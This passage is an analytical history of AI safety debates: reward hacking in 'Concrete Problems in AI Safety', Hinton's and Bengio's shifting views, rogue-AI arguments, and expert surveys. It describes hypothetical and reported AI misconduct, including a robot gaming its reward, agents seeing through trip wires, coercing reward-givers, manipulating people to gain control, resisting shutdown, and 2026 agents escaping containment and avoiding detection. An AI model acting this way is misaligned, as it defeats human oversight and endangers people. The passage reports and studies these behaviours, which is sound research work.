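Reward hacking is the closest to perverse instantiation, and a hypothetical cleaning robot shows how hard it is to avoid. The robot works in an office with 20 messes and takes three minutes to clean each one. Its designer first makes it lose a point per minute for every mess it can see. The robot would lose 3 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 630 points over the hour it takes to clean the office, but none if it switched off its camera at the start.

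The designer then tries awarding one point for each mess cleaned. A robot that cleans only the existing messes earns 20 points and stops. If it instead uses the remaining seven hours of its shift to make new messes and clean them up, spending one minute making each mess and three minutes cleaning it, it can earn another 105. The designer next notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using it, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

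Amodei and colleagues suggested about ten partial remedies. A cap of 20 on the total reward would remove any gain from making extra messes, but it wouldn't help with the camera, because a robot that sees nothing already has a perfect score. Several different measures of cleanliness would be harder to game than one, unless the same trick worked on all of them. Designers could also set a trip wire, a deliberate weakness, and shut the robot down if it exploited it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable enough agent might recognize the trip wire and misbehave less obviously.

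The vase problem is also hard to solve with a simple formula. If the robot were penalised for the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present state and its starting state, it would try to stop other people from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing would be better, though "doing nothing" is a poor standard for a robot that is holding a heavy box. Another idea is to limit the robot's influence, measured by how much its choice of action determines what happens next. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

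### Why the field found this version easier to accept

LeCun could agree with nearly all of this without retracting anything he had said in interviews. Amodei and colleagues did not forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and their argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion. They said that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to speculative, imprecise discussions, and they cited two of Bostrom's academic critics on this point. Amodei and colleagues also used the field's own vocabulary and proposed experiments that a graduate student could run, such as training an agent to move a block through a room full of vases without telling it to avoid them.

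They also had an answer to LeCun's remark that people would have to be very stupid to let AI become a threat. They thought bad objectives had general causes, such as the robot seeing only part of the office, and did not come only from incompetent designers. If they are right, hiring better engineers will not be enough to prevent bad objectives.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" retains some of Bostrom's argument. Its example of an agent that sees through a trip wire is a milder version of his treacherous turn. Amodei and colleagues also noted that when a person provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. The paper also benefited from the public debate, since part of its funding came from a Future of Life Institute grant programme that Musk had helped to pay for.

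But a researcher could work on all five problems and still think the idea of AI causing extinction absurd. Amodei and colleagues found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, though they thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful. A researcher could agree with that without expecting a catastrophe. The paper's popularity is therefore good evidence that researchers came to regard safety as a proper technical subject, but weak evidence that they accepted Bostrom's conclusion.

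Later work kept using the classification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduces safety with the cleaning robot, alongside a later list of problems that also covers the wider setting in which people use a system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and examines what the technical definitions miss. By then Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, two of the 2016 paper's authors, had co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei was warning publicly about the extreme scenarios that the 2016 paper had set aside.

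### Legg's and Sutton's dates against the record

Legg's forecast is the more precise of the two. In 2009 he expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028 and gave a 90 per cent interval of 2018 to 2036, according to Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). At the end of 2011 he described the forecast as a log-normal curve, with a long tail towards later dates, a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Such a curve has a median of about 2027.

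He told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind, and in December 2025 he repeated his estimate of 50 per cent by 2028. The middle of his forecast has stayed the same, but he gave late dates more probability in 2011 than in 2009. His 2009 interval leaves about 5 per cent for dates after 2036, if he meant to split the remaining probability evenly between earlier and later dates. In his 2011 interview he left 10 per cent for dates after 2050, and so more than that for dates after 2036.

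His shorter-term forecasts were somewhat too early. He expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard ranking did so in 2022. He also expected an impressive early AGI by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that played video games, captioned pictures, chatted and moved a robot arm, came close in 2022, though it did not process sound.

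Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they could finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. But they still misread pictures in ways that few adults would, so they fell short of AGI in the full sense and his forecast had not quite come true. His caveat fits the current argument over whether AI has reached human level, but it also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong.

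Sutton said in Puerto Rico that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes, and he had elsewhere predicted an intelligence explosion near the middle of the century. Rapid progress since 2015 makes that date look cautious, but Sutton doesn't see most of this progress as evidence for his prediction. He told Patel in 2025 that large language models were a dead end because they have no real goals and do not keep learning from experience.

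Both forecasts have held up far better than Ng's suggestion that dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away, but they don't show that people who expect AI soon are usually right. Legg's thesis quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

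## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: statements compared over time

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. By the end of May 2023, Hinton and Bengio were both warning that AI might wipe out humanity, while LeCun still dismissed the idea. A researcher who starts to sound alarmed may have changed their forecast of when superintelligent AI will arrive or their view of what it would do. They may also have held the same beliefs for years and only now feel free to state them.

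### Hinton in 2015

Hinton met Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015, and Khatchadourian recorded their conversation in the New Yorker profile. Hinton said he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and he counted himself among the hopeless. When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton answered that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he did the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

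Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because biology has wired her to respond, but there were few other cases of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

Eight years before his famous warning, Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves. He also thought such a machine was possible. In an older profile in University of Toronto Magazine, he saw nothing to stop people from building truly intelligent machines. But 2070 was beyond his likely lifetime, and he spent his public efforts on nearer dangers. In 2017 he called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2018 he said he expected systems to take over more and more routine work, rather than a single robot to be suddenly smarter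 than people.

### Why he left Google

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that general-purpose AI might be less than 20 years away. On that estimate it could arrive before 2043, at least 27 years earlier than he had told Bostrom. In May he told the New York Times that he had left Google, and that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

Hinton's departure from Google was only partly the protest that the press presented it as. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him as saying that he could not discuss AI safety freely as long as Google paid him, but also reports his view that Google had been "very responsible". In an oral-history interview with the University of Edinburgh a year later, Hinton, who was 75 when he resigned, said he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. His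 forecast had already changed before he became more willing to speak in the spring of his resignation.

### What digital networks can do that brains cannot

Hinton's technical reason for changing his mind came from comparing digital networks with brains. A network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Engineers can load the same weights into many computers, let each copy learn from different data, and then combine what the copies learned. Hinton told the BBC that this was like having 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

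Suppose one connection has a strength of 0.50 in two copies of a network. The first copy trains on chemistry texts, and it would make fewer errors on them if the strength rose by 0.04. The second trains on law, and it would make fewer errors if the strength fell by 0.02. The computers average the two changes and set the strength to 0.51 in both copies. Once they have done this for every connection, the copies are identical again, and each has learned a little chemistry and a little law.

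Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring, so the connection strengths in one would be useless to another. People have to teach each other in words. If 10,000 people each spent a year on a different subject, and learning from a teacher took a tenth of that time, each of them would need about 1,000 years of lessons to catch up on the other subjects. Ten thousand copies of a network could each have learned all 10,000 subjects by the end of the first year.

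In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports another of Hinton's comparisons, between a doctor who has seen a thousand patients and one who has seen 100 million. The second doctor would have seen about a thousand cases of a disorder that affects one patient in 100,000, while the first would probably have seen none.

Little of this was new in 2023. Google's engineers had been training single networks across many machines since about 2012, Bostrom's book listed copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds, and a member of Numenta's forum had done similar arithmetic in 2018. Hinton's opinion of the brain, however, had changed. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than brains. In late 2022 he was studying what he called mortal computation, in which a network learns to exploit the physical quirks of its own chip.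 Such a chip could run on very little power, but its knowledge couldn't be copied to another chip and would be lost with the hardware, as it is with brains. Then large language models convinced him that digital networks might also learn in a better way than brains do.

As evidence for that, he said that a model such as GPT-4 has far fewer connections than a brain yet knows a thousand times as much as a person. On his rough figures of a trillion connections against 100 trillion, that is 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. But the comparison leaves out how much each has to learn from. A person lives for about two billion seconds, so a brain has some 50,000 connections for every second of experience. A large language model is trained on trillions of words, which is at least about one word for every connection. The brain may be good at learning a lot from little experience, while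 the network may be good at packing a lot of text into few connections. Andrew Ng had made the point about learning from little experience in 2015, when he noted that translation systems needed much more text than people did.

The argument about sharing still holds despite this objection. Even if each copy learns less efficiently than a person, thousands of copies can make up for it, provided somebody pays for the computers and data.

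### From knowing more to taking control

In the talk that Brown describes, Hinton agreed with LeCun and Hawkins that people have built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI does not. But he feared that somebody would eventually give machines the ability to create their own subgoals. He said a machine would then quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with other goals. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and Hinton added little to it.

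He also answered the objection that people could always switch off or attack a machine's hardware. He said a system that had read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote would be very good at manipulation, so it could get people to pull levers it could not pull itself.

In the Edinburgh interview Hinton described another way for machines to acquire motives. A robot that works in the world must avoid injuring itself, he said, so engineers would have to build in some sense of self-preservation. This challenges Hawkins and LeCun, who both relied on engineers having no reason to add such a drive. But engineers can design a robot to avoid damage without designing it to avoid shutdown. For example, it could avoid falling downstairs but still let its owner turn it off. Hinton called self-preservation the beginning of a slippery path but did not say what would lead a machine further down it.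 He thought it improbable, though perhaps possible, that people could build superintelligent beings and keep them under control.

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton offered the relationship between a mother and her baby as a model for living with more intelligent machines. In 2015 he had treated it as the exception that underlined how hopeless control looked. He now argued that people would fail if they tried to dominate such machines, and that developers should try to build in something like maternal instincts, so that the machines would care about people even after overtaking them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

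The proposal fits his account of the danger better than an off switch does. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring, so machines' tendency to preserve their goals would benefit people. But evolution took millions of years to produce maternal care, and a mother decides when her baby sleeps and what it eats rather than obeying it. If the analogy holds, people would be safe and looked after, but machines would be in charge. Designers would also still have to specify what caring means, which was the difficulty with the machine told to make people smile.

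Between 2015 and 2025, Hinton changed his forecast by decades and began to campaign. He still thought that more intelligent beings tend to gain control over less intelligent ones, though he drew slightly more hope from the one exception he knew of.

### Bengio before ChatGPT

In January 2015 Bengio signed the open letter on making AI beneficial. Hinton and LeCun also signed it, but the signatories' levels of worry varied widely, and Bengio's was low. He told Sofge, for an article in Popular Science, that the public did not realise how primitive the systems were. He said researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse.

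A year later, Will Knight of MIT Technology Review asked Bengio about machines that improve themselves until they escape control. Bengio answered that AI did not work that way. He said that machine learning was slow and painstaking, and that a system improved only within its speciality, after millions of examples. In 2017 he endorsed the Asilomar principles, which were drawn up at a conference in California and include a call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. In 2019 he joined an exchange between LeCun and Stuart Russell on Facebook and pressed LeCun on machines clever enough to outwit their makers.

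He therefore knew the argument long before chatbots made it urgent. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter that the newsletter Transformer published in October 2026, Bengio wrote that he had not acted on it because he could not face the possibility that his life's work would do harm, and that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning". He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time, but he could no longer believe this once ChatGPT came out.

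His account is candid, but he gave it nearly four years after the event, while urging former students to make the same break. People also tend to remember their old views as less reasonable than they were. It was true in 2015 that nobody could build an artificial mouse. His mistake was to assume that because current systems were weak, there was plenty of time.

### "How Rogue AIs may Arise"

Bengio set out his new position in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post organized as definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behavior could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity.

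1. Brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match human intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would go on to surpass people, because copies can pool their experience and read the whole internet.
3. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues them.
4. If those goals did not guarantee human well-being, the system could do catastrophic harm.
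5. Somebody could therefore build a rogue AI as soon as researchers understand the principles of superintelligence.

The second step contains Hinton's argument about sharing. Bengio added that evolution was limited to a brain that runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 of the processors used to train language models draws around a million watts, about as much as 80,000 brains.

The steps in Bengio's 2023 argument resemble Bostrom's, except that there is no intelligence explosion. In 2016 Bengio had rejected the danger because machines improved themselves so slowly. In 2023 he argued that ordinary training and the advantages of digital hardware would let machines surpass people even without self-improvement, so the new argument does not depend on his old objection being wrong.

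Bengio concluded only that somebody *could* build a rogue AI, and Goertzel had complained that Bostrom, too, argued from what was possible. But Bengio also gave reasons to expect that somebody would. The simplest is that some people would do it on purpose. If ten million people had the means, and one in a million wanted to destroy humanity, there would be ten people to stop. Nuclear weapons have not posed this problem because a bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise, whereas a published recipe and cheap hardware might be enough for a rogue AI. This scenario doesn't require an engineer to make a mistake or a drive to arise by itself, so it avoids the objections that LeCun and Hawkins relied on.

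Bengio also described how well-meaning people might cause a disaster. Asked to fix climate change, a machine might design a virus that kills much of the population, because its instructions were unclear about harm and people were the main obstacle. He compared such a machine to a corporation told to maximise profit within the law. If polluting a river saves a company $50 million and the fine is $10 million, it may pollute and pay the fine. It may also lobby to change the law. LeCun had used the same comparison in 2017 to reassure people, arguing that society has rules to restrain companies. Bengio thought the rules worked only up to a point, and less well for more powerful companies.

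Bengio's argument lacks a premise that Bostrom's supplies. A rogue machine would face people with powerful machines of their own, so being cleverer than every human would not guarantee victory. Bengio's argument therefore depends on attack being easier than defence, at least in some fields. That is plausible for engineered viruses, since one person can release a virus but governments have to vaccinate billions. It is less obvious for computer security, where defenders can use the same machines to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

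In his June *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio (2023) went through the objections he had been hearing, partly for himself, he said, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Critics had accused people like him of distracting attention from the discrimination and disinformation that AI was already causing. He replied that one set of regulations based on human rights could deal with both these harms and the catastrophic risks. Some measures, such as independent testing before release, do serve both purposes, but legislators and researchers still have to divide limited time between them.

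### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it, and said he would probably not have done so a year earlier. Hinton did not sign, because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors before he resigned and because he thought the request would fail. In the talk that Brown reports, he said that stopping might be rational but that competition between companies and between countries made it unlikely. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but the companies did not stop.

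On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton's and Bengio's names came first, ahead of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement gives no date, probability, mechanism or remedy, Hinton, who thought a pause unrealistic, could sign it alongside Bengio, who had asked for one, and executives who intended to keep building AI. Steve Omohundro, who had warned of AI drives in 2007, also signed.

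In August 2024 Hinton and Bengio both supported a California bill that would have required companies to assess the risks of their most expensive models before releasing them. They called the bill the "bare minimum". The governor vetoed it the next month.

### A scientist with no goals

Hinton has said that he has no simple solution to offer. Bengio has tried to build one. In the 2023 post on rogue AIs he wrote that people should avoid giving machines survival instincts, and that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency at all. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

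Its design, which Bengio and his colleagues call Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimate how probable each answer is. The system is meant to have no preference among outcomes. It could help with research. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

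The design combines several theories so that the guardrail's risk estimates are not overconfident. Suppose it assigns one theory a probability of 70 per cent, and on that theory an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. On the rival theory, which has a probability of 30 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 5, or about 1.6 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the more likely theory would allow it, because it would put the risk at 0.1 per cent.

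Scientist AI looks much like Hawkins's neocortex without an old brain, a model of the world that has no preferences about what happens. But Hawkins thought engineers would get this by default, while Bengio thinks it will take deliberate work, because the usual ways of training AI tend to produce agents. The design also inherits some of the problems that Byrnes raised about Hawkins's. Somebody has to define harm, and some method has to select which theories the computer spends time on. In July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), LawZero published a formal safety case, a structured argument that the approach is safe under stated assumptions. Such a proof can show that a Scientist AI would not act against its users, but it can't make a reckless company install one, a problem Bengio had recognised in 2023.

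Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with contributions from about a hundred experts. The report is a better guide to the evidence than to Bengio's opinions, because it records that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and it makes no policy recommendations.

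### Are they speaking outside their field?

Some critics say that Hinton and Bengio know how to train networks but have no special knowledge of forecasting, politics or war, which is a fair objection to some of their claims. Their expertise does cover how copies of a network share what they learn and how systems trained on rewards exploit badly chosen ones. But it doesn't extend to predicting when AI will reach human level, and Hinton's forecasts of AI progress have been poor in both directions. In 2016 he said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ them. A year earlier he had put human-level AI in 2070 or later, which now looks much too late. In December 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades. Nobody has the data to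 calculate such a number, so it is best read as a measure of how worried he is.

Other critics call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability and only imitate understanding. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that this was deeply wrong. He recalled that in the 1970s his colleagues in symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, were greatly impressed by a program that could put a simulated block into a box when told to. They took this as proof that it understood language. When a neural network does far more, he said, people of the same school object that it is only using statistical correlations, "as if statistical correlations aren't understanding". He also told the university that he had concentrated on the existential threat because so many people were dismissing it as science fiction.

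Hinton showed that his opponents had changed their standard, but their original judgment may have been wrong, in which case neither program understands anything. He also has a stake in the answer. As a student in 1972 he planned a system called LUDWIG (Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar), and for years his supervisor told him that neural networks were nonsense. Language models are close to what he had hoped to build. Whether a program is dangerous doesn't depend on whether it understands. A program that finds a weakness in a bank's software can empty the accounts either way.

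### What a change of mind is evidence for

LeCun has said that the people who are terrified of AGI are rarely the people who build AI models. In a 2023 video script, jai contrasted this remark with Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. Hinton and Bengio are two of the three researchers who shared a prize for founding the field, so their warnings refute any suggestion that only outsiders worry. They also had little to gain, since each was saying publicly that his life's work might have been a mistake.

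Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious, and that a leading researcher is three times as likely to change sides if it is. One conversion should raise the estimate to 25 per cent, and a second, wholly independent one would raise it to 50. But Hinton and Bengio are old collaborators who reacted to the same chatbots within a few months of each other, so the second conversion should add much less. LeCun saw the same chatbots and did not change his mind, which is some evidence against the danger.

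Readers can check Hinton's and Bengio's reasons without trusting either man, and some of the reasons are stronger than others. It is a fact about computers that digital copies can share what they learn. The claim that a more intelligent machine will end up in control rests on an analogy with animals and people, which Hinton had already drawn in 2015, and nothing he learned in 2023 made the analogy stronger. Their changes of mind are therefore most useful as evidence about timing, because both men knew the technology intimately, had expected slow progress, and were badly surprised by its speed.

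### Hinton and Bengio in late 2026

Bengio now warns about what AI systems are already doing. In September 2026 he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* about recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. LeCun blamed such incidents on badly designed sandboxes, while Bengio treated them as cases of misalignment. Days later Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". His October letter urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies, which went further than anything he had asked for in 2023.

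If the most cautious people follow that advice and leave, fewer of them will be involved when the companies decide whether to release a model. Hinton has been warmer towards at least one company. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he was pleased that Anthropic was warning about its own technology, though he also said that developers were creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

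In 2023 Hinton partly regretted his life's work, but consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. In November 2026 he said of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it," a remark TechRadar used as a headline. According to Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*, he still thought AI could bring a wonderful future, and expected people to find out within a decade whether they could manage the risks.

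Hinton also said that within a year AI could cause a large accident, such as a temporary collapse of financial systems or electricity grids. Because he said only that it could happen, a year without such an accident would not prove him wrong. Such an accident would not settle his dispute with LeCun either, because LeCun has always expected engineers to make mistakes and learn from them.

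## Surveys, lists of names and open letters: how common were these views?

In 2015 journalists and bloggers argued over whether AI researchers were worried about superintelligence, and each side made its case mostly by naming researchers who agreed with it. A list of names can refute the claim that nobody in a field holds a view, but it can't show what share of the field does. Several people tried to measure that share with surveys.

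### Rival lists of experts

For his January 2015 article in Popular Science, Erik Sofge interviewed LeCun, Bengio, and the founders of the start-up Vicarious, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix. George had earlier helped Hawkins found Numenta, so he came from the brain-inspired group. Sofge said he had picked these researchers for their experience in machine learning, without regard to their published opinions. But he generalised from these four people to all "genuine A.I. researchers", who he said were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them.

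Popular Science's March issue carried a shorter version, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in which Bengio said that people in his field worried about fear-mongering. He feared that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger "might take people like us as targets". Ramez Naam's post for Marginal Revolution that May took its LeCun quotation from Sofge's interview, so the two articles were not independent samples of opinion in the field.

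Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, answered with a list of his own. To be included, a person had to be a professor with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". He found ten living researchers, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Legg, Hutter, Schmidhuber, Sutton, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and David McAllester, whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue.

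Alexander's list mixes people who feared superintelligence with people who merely expected it, because of the "and/or" in its criteria. McAllester called machines that design better machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Alexander therefore refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher believed in superintelligence, but fewer than ten of the living researchers he listed were clearly afraid of it.

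One reader compared AI researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since people who are optimistic about a discovery are more likely to enter the relevant field. Alexander accepted that AI researchers might be biased. He objected only to critics who dismissed them as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that left no one those critics could trust.

Alexander also thought the two sides agreed on more than the coverage implied. Sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic, and the leaders of the risk movement accepted both points. LeCun had said that precautionary measures and ethics panels were needed even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and distant. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom newspapers often presented as a sceptic, thought the stakes high enough that "it's worth investing time and effort to be proactive".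 Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, endorsed Alexander's reading on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which she had co-founded.

This agreement was real but limited. Two people could both want a few bright people to look into the risk even if one put the chance of catastrophe at one in three and the other at one in a million. Alexander acknowledged that researchers still disagreed seriously about how soon to act, mainly because they disagreed about whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to respond.

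Reports of what researchers said in private also conflicted. Russell found that senior people who had never voiced concern publicly took the issue very seriously in private, while Lee Gomes of IEEE Spectrum had found researchers ruder about the Singularity in private than in public. Both may have been right, since people tend to confide in those they expect to agree with them.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

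The Future of Life Institute tried to get researchers to speak candidly by keeping reporters out. About 70 people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015 and agreed not to repeat one another's remarks without permission. The programme, published in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included all three groups of researchers. On the Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis and George spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI. Sutton and Joscha Bach, who had designed a cognitive architecture, joined the panel. Poggio is in the group photograph.

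The organisers waited until the afternoon to take up the question of whether machines would have goals. Bostrom, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Most press coverage did not separate the question of timing from the question of goals.

Participants received a draft of an open letter, which the institute published about a week later as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter refers once to "potential pitfalls" without naming any, and never mentions superintelligence or extinction. An attached document on research priorities covered jobs, law and reliable software, as well as the possibility of losing control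 of a superintelligence. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer list for grant applicants, discussed loss of control in more detail, with sections on trip wires and on detecting a machine's intent to deceive.

Poggio and George signed the letter, as did Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Sutskever from deep learning, and Goertzel and Bach from cognitive architectures. AI Magazine printed the names of the earliest signatories, and Hawkins, Ng and Schmidhuber are not among them. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, so the three may have signed without appearing in the printed list.

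Yudkowsky and LeCun both signed the letter, so a signature is almost no evidence of whether a person expected a catastrophe. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute, had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging the field's reputation. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes Selman, who had contributed to the letter, as saying that a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us". He added that a few people could study it, and that one purpose of the letter was to calm the hysteria in the press. The BBC nevertheless reported that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research.

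The magazine's writer said researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in "the extreme minority", but gave no figures. After Musk announced his $10 million for safety research, the writer added a note admitting to having underplayed the institute's interest in the subject.

### Four groups of experts

Some researchers feared a machine takeover long before this dispute. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

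Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the results in his book and his TED talk. They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might have put some people off. Instead they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

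For each group, the table gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of such a machine. It also gives the median chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of that point, and the mean chance of an "existential catastrophe".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Year of 50% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
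|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

People at the AGI conferences, where architecture builders met, expected human-level machines only ten years earlier than the highly cited authors did. The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The conference group was nearly sure of superintelligence within another 30 years, which the cited authors thought as likely as not. It put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent on average, three times the cited authors' figure, but it also gave more weight to an "extremely good" outcome, at 28 per cent against 20. Goertzel, a leading figure at these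 conferences, thought the odds of AGI killing everybody were "not that high", but the group's average suggests that many of his colleagues were more worried.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people at conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted. The highly cited authors, on average, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in five. If only they and the Greek researchers had replied, the average estimate for existential catastrophe would have been about 7 per cent instead of 18.

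### Etzioni's single question

In March 2016 Etzioni had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence send a survey to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for major contributions to the field. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI progress, records the survey's only question on its page *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent.

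- In the next 10 years: 0 per cent
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- Never: 25 per cent

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline of his article in MIT Technology Review denied that experts thought superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought late dates were more likely than the experts in his own survey did. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man was worried. Dafoe and Russell added that the headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence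 inevitable.

This objection refutes the headline, but the survey is still good evidence that few eminent researchers expected superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case when they wrote that more than half of the highly cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15 per cent chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe, and those authors gave it 8 per cent on average.

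Also, only 29 of the 100 cited authors replied. If 15 of the 29 gave such an answer, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15 to 86 per cent, depending on what the other 71 believed.

Etzioni agreed in his reply that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

### Authors at the main machine-learning conferences

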